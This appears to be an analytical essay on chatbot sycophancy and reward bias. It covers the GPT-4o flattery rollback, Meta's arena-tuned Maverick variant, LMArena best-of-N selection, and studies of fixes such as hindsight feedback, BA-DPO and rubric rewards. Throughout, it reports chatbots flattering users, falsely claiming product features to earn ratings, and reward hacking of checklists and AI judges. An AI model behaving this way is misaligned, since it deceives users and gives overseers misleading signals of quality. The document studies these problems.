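OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before a launch: tests on fixed sets of prompts, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and A/B tests. The fixed prompts covered subjects such as maths, coding and general chat, and the results looked good. The safety evaluations focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might cause. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules of behaviour discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

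Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the update's responses to those of the other candidates and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs ratings, among other measures, so the test partly measured the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to earn.

A test like that is a good way to tell whether training worked, but a poor way to tell whether the reward was sensible. Suppose flattery raises the share of answers that get a thumbs-up from 1% to 1.2%, whether or not the answers are any better. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings learns to flatter, and the A/B test then shows 20% more of them. The more the chatbot exploits people's liking for flattery, the better its result. In Meta's live test of hearts, the researchers could see the downside because they also tracked a helpfulness score learned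 from annotators.

The rate at which users return is a somewhat more independent measure, since it doesn't require them to press a button. But someone who enjoys being praised may both press thumbs-up and come back the next day. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when it collects feedback. If it measured satisfaction by daily return during a short trial, the April update would pass again.

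Only the expert testers had doubts about the update, and accounts differ on how clearly they expressed them. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Managers gave the favourable numbers more weight than a few experts' impressions and released the update.

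The users who liked the update in the A/B test were probably not the same people who hated it after launch. An A/B test averages over everyone in it, most of whom never post about ChatGPT, while public complaints come from the minority who care enough to write. If 1% of 500 million users had disliked the change, that would have been 5 million people. A test may also end before users tire of the praise.

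OpenAI said that problems with personality, reliability and similar issues could block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. The commitment to block launches matters most here, because if OpenAI had only improved its A/B tests, user approval would still have decided what it released.

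### Sycophancy measurements in GPT-5

By August 2025, OpenAI was using sycophancy scores to train its models as well as to test them. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored how sycophantic answers were in conversations resembling those on ChatGPT, and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the main model's share of sycophantic answers was 69% lower than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

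These are large improvements, and the second comparison used a random sample of real answers. But OpenAI didn't give the starting rate. A 69% fall could be a drop from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. OpenAI also didn't say whether it used the same method to score sycophancy for the reward and in the evaluation. If it did, it partly repeated the arrangement that failed in April, though with a much better measure. A chatbot could learn to avoid the obvious flattery the scorer detects while still agreeing in subtler ways.

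User choices also influenced GPT-5. ChatGPT used a router to decide whether the fast model or the reasoning model should answer, and OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals that included how often users preferred a response, when they switched models, and measured correctness. If users preferred the more agreeable model, the router could learn to choose that model more often, although the correctness signal would work against this.

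Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the organisation Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. In an October 2025 addendum to the system card, OpenAI added tests, including some for emotional reliance. It had consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. The added tests cover problems that a sycophancy score could miss, since a chatbot can encourage someone to depend on it without endorsing any false belief.

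### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested at losing a model that others had called too flattering. VentureBeat describes users organising under the hashtag #Keep4o and praising the model's conversational tone and emotional responsiveness. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

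OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to please users. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson defended attention to whether people return, saying it shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That is often true, but the April update had also scored well on whether people returned.

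OpenAI (2026) announced in January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It said that requests for GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some users planned street protests at the company's offices, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that others tried to build their own versions of the model. The model remained available to developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

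The 0.1% figure suggests that the protesters were a small minority, but it probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, most of those users couldn't have chosen GPT-4o. Many others use whatever model appears first.

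The protests are good evidence that some people greatly valued the old personality, but not that it was good for them or that they wanted to hear falsehoods. A user may have missed its patience, humour or way of helping with a story. The users who disliked the April flattery and those who missed GPT-4o in August may have been different people, and no single default could have pleased both groups.

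OpenAI responded by offering more than one personality. By the end of November 2025, users could choose styles such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and by January 2026 they could also adjust warmth and enthusiasm. With several styles, OpenAI doesn't have to find a single one that suits everyone. This works best if warmth and agreement are separate, so that someone can ask for a friendly chatbot and still hear that their plan is bad. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest they can be, since a warm tone by itself swayed people no more than a machine-like one, but training may not keep them separate.

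### A personality reward that spread

A reward meant for one chatbot personality can affect the others. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI explains why its models had started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The cause was a reward designed to encourage "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. OpenAI doesn't say that this reward came from users' ratings, so the case is evidence about rewards in general, not about user ratings.

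Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI then tracked the words through training and found that as they became more common in responses with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions.

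OpenAI suggests that the reward made the words more common in the model's answers, and that some of those answers then became examples for further training, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding product, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

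This is a much stronger explanation than the one OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, because it includes measurements of the suspected reward. Mentions of goblins were also easier to investigate than flattery, because a computer can count the word "goblin", while someone has to judge whether "that's a great idea" is flattery or a fair assessment.

OpenAI has continued to adjust ChatGPT's style. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that one aim of GPT-5.3 Instant was to feel less "cringe". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) promised more enjoyable conversations and a more natural tone, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) mentions fewer gratuitous emoji. OpenAI replaced that version four weeks later. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, an OpenAI research lead called the earlier version "too bullet pilled", apparently meaning too fond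 of bullet points, and said the new one was also less sycophantic. Android Authority reports that a further update made the model "more fun to talk to".

These later reports describe nothing on the scale of April 2025, but they don't show that the problem has gone. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report, described OpenAI as putting more emphasis on contradicting users when that is justified. Some users say ChatGPT flatters as much as ever, though a reporter who ran five tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* got a different impression. According to Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report, Stanford researchers found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models had faded, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. They also found that three had grown,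 including the tendency to agree with users. That is compatible with OpenAI's measurements for GPT-5, since one company can improve on its worst model while others get worse.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025 and advertised its LMArena score of 1417, second only to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking mattered to developers, who could download Maverick and build products with it. However, The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that the score belonged to a different model, which Meta described in small print as an "experimental chat version" that it had "optimized for conversationality".

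LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes, and added the released version to the site. The experimental model wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It ranked second without style control and fifth with it. A week after the launch, the released version ranked 32nd, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*.

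These ranks suggest that length and formatting explain only a small part of the difference between the two versions. Adjusting for them lowered the experimental model by three places, but the released model ranked another 27 places below that. Voters may have preferred the experimental version for its chattiness and enthusiasm, which style control didn't measure, or for better answers. Style control also uses a regression fitted to all models, which can underestimate how much formatting helped this one. A small gap in scores can produce a large gap in ranks.

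In Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, a reporter who read the battles was baffled to see voters consistently choose wordy and often incorrect answers. This is one reader's impression. Testing it would require checking the facts in both answers without knowing which had won, then comparing the accuracy of winners and losers.

In a statement reproduced by the independent AI researcher Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". The site's rules hadn't explicitly forbidden submitting such a model, but LMArena promised to update its policies. Meta's spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also performed well on LMArena.

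Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained on benchmark test sets, and blamed uneven early performance on faulty implementations by the services running the model. His denial is consistent with the small print, because a developer can tune a model to please voters without seeing the questions they will ask. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

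Meta didn't publish how it had tuned the experimental model, so outsiders can't tell whether it used arena votes, its own annotators' choices or simply instructions to be friendlier. Meta used this model, which had won approval in tests, to advertise a different one, and this mainly misled developers choosing between models. The harm from GPT-4o was different because OpenAI gave hundreds of millions of people the same model that had won approval.

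### Testing many versions and publishing one

Maverick was one of many variants that companies tested on LMArena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected battles from LMArena and identified 27 private Meta variants on the main site in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including the site for image tasks. Google had 10 on the main site between January and March. Companies could choose to publish only the score of the variant they released.

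Choosing the model variant that voters like most is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single answers. A company that does this is optimising for voters' approval even if it never trains on their votes.

Some of the winner's lead may be luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the difference was statistical noise, since the two scores' margins of error overlapped. But this supports the researchers' argument, because a company with several noisy scores can publish the highest one.

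The margin of error gives an estimate of this advantage. If the margin is 20 points, the standard error is about 10. The highest score among 27 equally good variants will on average be about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high. That variant would then be predicted to win 53% of battles against an equally good rival. Votes cast after the release don't have this bias, so if the model collects as many again, the excess falls to about 10 points.

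The two sides disagree about how much this matters in practice. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave much larger gains than LMArena's analysis, but their paper reports about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another, which can't both be right for the same simulation. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and that this spread determined the result. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the gain shrank as new votes arrived. The rough estimate above is closer to LMArena's figure.

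LMArena's calculation covers only luck. If voters really do like one variant more than the others, choosing it produces a lasting gain. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena regards such gains as legitimate because, it argues, any substantial rise has to come from a better model. "Better" here means better liked by arena voters, who also reward length and bold text. In its description of pre-release testing, LMArena calls it "a positive thing" when testing and data help models optimise for millions of people's preferences, but whether that is true depends on which preferences the models learn to satisfy.

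The site said any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It promised to state this more explicitly. It also promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes. Willison was disappointed that an early reply from the site did not address companies choosing the best of many private scores. The provisional label accounts for the luck in that choice, but does not remove the incentive to build a version for the arena.

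Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the ranking, and they disclosed this. LMArena was becoming a company with $100 million in funding, and its business depends on developers trusting its scores.

### Training on arena data

Singh and colleagues also tested what a company gains by training on arena data. They fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with the same amount of training, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the examples from arena battles. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of a Llama model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from arena users.

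| Share of arena data | Wins against the Llama model on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. If arena voters judged the way GPT-4o did, that rise would add about 200 arena points, far more than could be gained by picking the luckiest of the private variants.

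LMArena objected that the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the live site, because ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human judges. Singh and colleagues had relied on the benchmark's 98.6% correlation with human rankings. But that figure describes models in general, and a model trained specifically on arena data could gain more on the benchmark than in human rankings.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of voters' tastes. Training on arena conversations teaches a model what kinds of questions arena users ask as well as what answers they like, and some questions recur. Of the prompts Singh and colleagues received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have trained two models on the same arena prompts, one on the winning answers and one on the losing answers, so that any difference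 between the models would come from the votes.

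## Trials of ways to correct the signal

A developer who knows that people overrate flattery or length can ask them a different question, correct the reward model trained on their choices, or train on something other than their preferences. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on small open models and often with language models in place of users.

### Asking again once the outcome is known

A shopper who asks a chatbot which television has 8K resolution can rate the answer at once, but won't find out whether it was true until the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings given after the outcome make better training data. They simulated advice services for shopping, restaurants and online courses. A language model played the customer, asked the chatbot about three options, picked one or none, and then judged which of two such conversations had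 served it better. It judged straight away in the ordinary version, but in the hindsight version it first learned whether its choice had met its requirement.

The researchers also scored how well the customer had done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. For any other purchase, the score was the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8. Training a chatbot on immediate judgements in the shopping service raised satisfaction but pushed this score below zero, because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Training on judgements made with hindsight raised both satisfaction and the score.

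The team then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after deciding (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to return the item | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have missed the difference.

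The method can help even if the simulated outcome is inaccurate, as long as that outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The simulator doesn't see the conversation, so falsely promising that a television is 8K can improve the immediate rating but doesn't affect whether the television turns out to be 8K.

This is stronger evidence than most remedies have, because real people used the trained chatbots. But a language model supplied the training judgements, and the participants shopped for requirements the researchers had assigned, with answers written in advance. People who bought nothing also learned nothing more, so they would not have known to mark down a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the score was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate judgements and 0.667 after training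 on hindsight, a small improvement. Hindsight would be harder to use for advice about a quarrel, since the outcome may take months to appear and can't be looked up in a product table.

### Filtering the choices or splitting the question

Developers often keep only the comparisons on which annotators agree. This removes careless clicks, but it can strengthen a bias that the annotators share. Suppose four annotators judge every mixed pair in the muscle example, and each independently chooses the agreeing answer 55% of the time. All four would choose it in 9.2% of pairs (0.55⁴), and all four would choose the correction in 4.1% (0.45⁴). The agreeing answer would then win 69% of the unanimous pairs, which raises the reward gap from 0.20 to 0.80. Real unanimous pairs would also include more cases where one answer is plainly better, so the filtering could strengthen or weaken the bias overall.

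Ferrara and colleagues found some evidence that accounting for disagreement among annotators doesn't remove a bias they share. They tested Group-DRO, a method that reweights groups of annotators during training, on data with a planted bias. It removed only 4–18% of the change that the bias caused in the chatbot, and on real comparisons it didn't reduce the growth in answer length.

Keeping only strong preferences should help if people fall back on length or tone in close calls, but that is still a guess, and it discards a lot of data. Asking annotators for their reasons would identify those who admit to picking the longer answer, but probably not those who pick a confident falsehood, because they sincerely believe it is more accurate. Having strangers judge answers instead of the person who wrote the prompt should reduce agreement with mistaken beliefs, if the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues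 is right. It wouldn't have helped with the televisions, since a stranger can't check the resolution either.

A developer can also replace the overall choice with separate criteria. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order of three quality levels much better than their checklist scores did, with average correlations of 0.91 and 0.15, where 1 is a perfect match. Comparisons also took less than half the time. AI graders showed the same pattern. These results are a reason not to assume that separate criteria are more reliable. However, the better document was nearly always the longer one, so the experiment can't establish that an overall choice is less biased.

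### Modelling the annotator's bias

In Ferrara and colleagues' method, bias-adjusted direct preference optimisation (BA-DPO), the developer names a feature that may sway annotators, such as being much longer than the other answer. During training, the method estimates a number, θ, for how strongly annotators favour that feature. BA-DPO can then attribute part of a choice to the annotator's bias, whereas ordinary DPO has to account for the whole choice by changing the chatbot.

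Take a long and a short answer that training has not yet separated. Under DPO, either choice moves the chatbot with a weight of 0.5. If θ is 0.8, about what BA-DPO learned for length on the smaller of two models, a choice of the long answer gets a weight of 1/(1 + exp(0.8)), or 0.31, and a choice of the short one gets 0.69. Suppose the long answer wins 73% of the time, as it did in MultiPref. The net push towards length is then

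DPO: 0.73 × 0.5 − 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.23
BA-DPO: 0.73 × 0.31 − 0.27 × 0.69 = 0.04

The researchers tested this against a known bias by adding a signature to each answer in a public dataset and simulating 60 annotators who mostly favoured certain kinds of name. The smaller chatbot signed with a typically female name 50% of the time before training, 96% after DPO and 55% after BA-DPO. Across two kinds of name and two models, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift without lowering the quality score from a separate reward model.

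On MultiPref, with real annotators, BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added. R-DPO, an older method with a fixed length penalty, removed 77–89%, which wasn't necessarily better, because its scores then favoured short answers more than the annotators did. The quality scores are hard to interpret because the reward model that produced them also gives long answers higher scores, and no users tried the chatbots.

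BA-DPO corrects only the features that the developer names. It can't measure how much of a shared preference is bias, because the votes don't contain that information. By default, it keeps a named feature about as common as it was before preference training, so any excess that was already there remains.

### Editing the reward model

Another approach keeps the comparisons but changes the reward model after training. In 2024, Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman used a linear probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to measure sycophancy inside a reward model, and subtracted the result from the reward. They reported that optimising against the corrected reward made several open models less sycophantic. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues later derived also lowers the reward for agreeing answers, but it includes a rule for how much to subtract.

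*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. A reward model's last step is a weighted sum of internal numbers. The researchers used controlled rewrites, such as longer and shorter versions of one answer, to find which combination of those numbers tracks each feature, and then reduced that combination's weight in the sum. They made each reduction as large as they could without losing more than a set amount of accuracy on the original preferences. For a new set of answers, the software selects the reductions that seem to matter most, without needing data on which answers people prefer.

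The average accuracy of five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on one test of resistance to style, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on another. The largest gain was on a set of arena votes in which style conflicts with the voters' choice, where accuracy rose from well below chance (32.8%) to about chance (50.8%).

Liu and colleagues also trained two small chatbots with one of the edited reward models and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers. The first chatbot's score for unnecessary length rose from 0.53 to 0.74 with the original reward, but only to 0.58 with the edited one. Its sycophancy score rose from 0.06 to 0.08 with the original reward and fell to 0.04 with the edited one. With the edited reward, the second chatbot's length score fell from 0.66 to 0.55 and its sycophancy score from 0.06 to 0.03. The judge rated the answers as good as or better than those produced with the original reward.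 The results are encouraging, but sycophancy scores were low throughout, and the reward model used for training was the one that had improved most on two of the three benchmarks.

### Why removing one bias can strengthen another

*Reward Bias Substitution* describes a problem that could affect any of these corrections. Features of answers tend to occur together, so removing the reward for one feature can change how much of another the chatbot produces, even if the reward for the second stays the same.

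Suppose a reward model scores answers as 0.4 × length + 0.3 × confidence, with both features measured in standard deviations from the base policy's average. Long answers contain more caveats, so the two have a correlation of −0.5. If the features follow bell curves, the covariance formula from the theory section gives these changes at β = 1:

change in length = 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25
change in confidence = 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10

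Now remove length from the reward. The changes become

change in length = −0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15
change in confidence = 0.3

The answers get shorter, as the developer intended, but confidence rises three times as much as before, because the reward for length had limited the rise by favouring answers with caveats. If the correlation between length and confidence were +0.5 instead, removing the reward for length would reduce the rise in confidence from 0.5 to 0.3. Whether a correction helps or harms therefore depends partly on the answers the chatbot tends to write, since they determine the correlation.

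The researchers looked for this effect in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it with a public reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They did four training runs at each setting.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
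| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model states | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the larger penalty, answers became shorter and multiple-choice accuracy held steady, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have judged the correction a success. But the model was wrong more often on open questions, and its stated confidence rose. Training without the penalty left trivia accuracy and stated confidence roughly unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes.

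The paper's explanation is that reward models score confident wording higher, and that a length penalty discourages the hedging that would otherwise temper it. This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and the fall in accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 extra points. The researchers didn't measure whether the reward had come to depend more on confidence in the trained model's answers. They also tested only one chatbot and one reward model, and the 95% interval for trivia accuracy under the larger penalty is 29% to 52%. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence that the reward for confident wording caused it.

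Penalising length could in principle also encourage sycophancy. Among 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. But in the training run, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the model abandoned a correct answer when challenged (58%, 65% and 60%).

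Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar shift between two other features, length and Markdown. At its published strength, R-DPO cut the smaller chatbot's answers to 138 tokens, less than half their length before preference training. But 70% of them used Markdown, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO.

### Checking a correction on the trained chatbot

Most tests of reward models use a fixed set of answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score from such a test can show whether a correction will work, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The two-feature example illustrates the basic reason, since the reward for confidence on a fixed set is 0.3 before and after the correction, however length and confidence are correlated in the chatbot's own answers. The proof applies one corrected reward model to four different chatbots. The benchmark results are identical, but one chatbot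 improves without developing a second bias, another improves but develops one, a third develops the second bias without improving, and a fourth gets worse without developing it.

To separate these cases, a developer has to train a chatbot with and without the correction, or at least compare best-of-N selections, and then measure quality and the features the correction did not target. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

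The researchers retested two published remedies for length bias by using five reward models to select the best of 64 answers to each prompt. One remedy estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But the selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, often because the reward models had begun to score short answers higher. The selected answers got better for two reward models and worse for two.

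The other remedy, a linear probe by Fein and colleagues, reduced the correlation within prompts for all five reward models. Its selections beat the uncorrected ones in 51.5–54.4% of comparisons for four of the models and in 46.2% for the fifth. Fein and two of his co-authors on the probe also worked on *Reward Bias Substitution*, so a retest by another group would be useful.

The paper surveys 30 published corrections, none of which came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five made answers worse in at least one setting. Twelve improved the trained or selected answers, but the studies didn't report what happened to a stated set of other features. The studies of the other thirteen didn't measure the effect on trained or selected answers.

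### Checklists and AI judges instead of preferences

If people's overall impressions are unreliable, a developer can write down what a good answer should contain. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a checklist, an AI judge decides which items an answer satisfies, and the reward is usually the weighted share of items satisfied. Unlike a reward model trained on votes, the checklist makes the standard visible. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which chatbots trained this way followed instructions better than those trained with a preference-based reward model.

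The judge can be wrong about whether an answer satisfies a rubric item. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained chatbots on medical and science questions and had three stronger models check the judge's decisions. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the items for which an answer had newly earned credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of those credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Typical mistakes were giving full credit for half of a two-part item or for a claim that the answer only implied. *MetaRubric* (2026) adds that a judge may still give credit for an item after the researchers delete the text that earned it.

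A better judge doesn't fix a poor checklist. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that Mahmoud and colleagues trained a chatbot using a strong judge and a checklist. AI judges given the checklist preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts, while AI judges without it preferred the original chatbot on 78.4%. About 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded including something, such as a particular fact about pregnancy. A longer answer has more chances to include it, and few items penalised padding or errors. Mahmoud and colleagues found that completeness improved while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. Answers can therefore grow longer without any annotator choosing the longer one, although critics blame this growth on annotators' tastes.

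*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of this problem to adding up the scores for individual items. If ten items count equally, an answer that omits an urgent referral can regain the lost points by including a reminder to drink water. The researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changes it.

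A 4-billion-parameter chatbot trained on this checklist reward wrote answers four times as long as before. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case. Across medical prompts, its checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Making the answers 42% shorter didn't help. Grouping the checklist items and giving credit only when every item in a group was satisfied recovered about a third of the loss. The full version of the remedy, which also cancels a group's credit for faults such as delaying urgent care, scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the checklist. Both scores are higher than with ordinary checklist training, but the score on the physicians' criteria is still well below its level before training.

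The damage didn't extend to every task. For writing tasks, two AI judges working without a checklist almost always preferred the trained chatbot. For science questions, one judge preferred the untrained chatbot in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. A developer who used only one of these judges would have reached a confident conclusion about science answers, and a developer who used the other would have reached the opposite conclusion.

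### Who decides what counts as bias

Each of these remedies depends on someone's view of what makes an answer better. The table lists who supplied that view and who checked the trained chatbot.

| Remedy | Source of the training signal | Who or what checked the result | Who chose what to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight feedback | A language model playing customers | 200 people, with prewritten answers | Researchers, who set each customer's requirement |
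| BA-DPO | Real annotators in one test, simulated ones in another | A reward model and measurements of the answers | The developer, who names the feature |
| BiasReducer | A public reward model, edited | Claude Sonnet 5 | Researchers, who listed seven features; software chose among them |
| Grouped checklists | An AI judge | AI judges, partly with physicians' criteria | Whoever wrote the checklist, and a model that grouped it |

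None of these trials took place in a product whose users had their own reasons for asking questions. Meta's limits on how far a new version could beat the old one came from live releases, but they restrain optimisation in general and don't correct a particular bias.

Treating length as a bias can be a mistake when annotators want the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two methods for reducing length bias more than doubled the error rate on such prompts. Ferrara and colleagues argue that deciding what counts as bias and what counts as quality is a normative choice that should involve the people it affects. They also recommend treating estimates of individual annotators' biases as personal data.

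Experts don't always agree on that division either. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a study in which three psychiatrists used a shared checklist to rate the same chatbot responses about mental health. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. Interviews showed that they differed because their approaches to treatment were incompatible, so more careful rating would not have removed the differences. A developer who wants to train on such ratings has to choose one approach, offer several, or average them into a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds.
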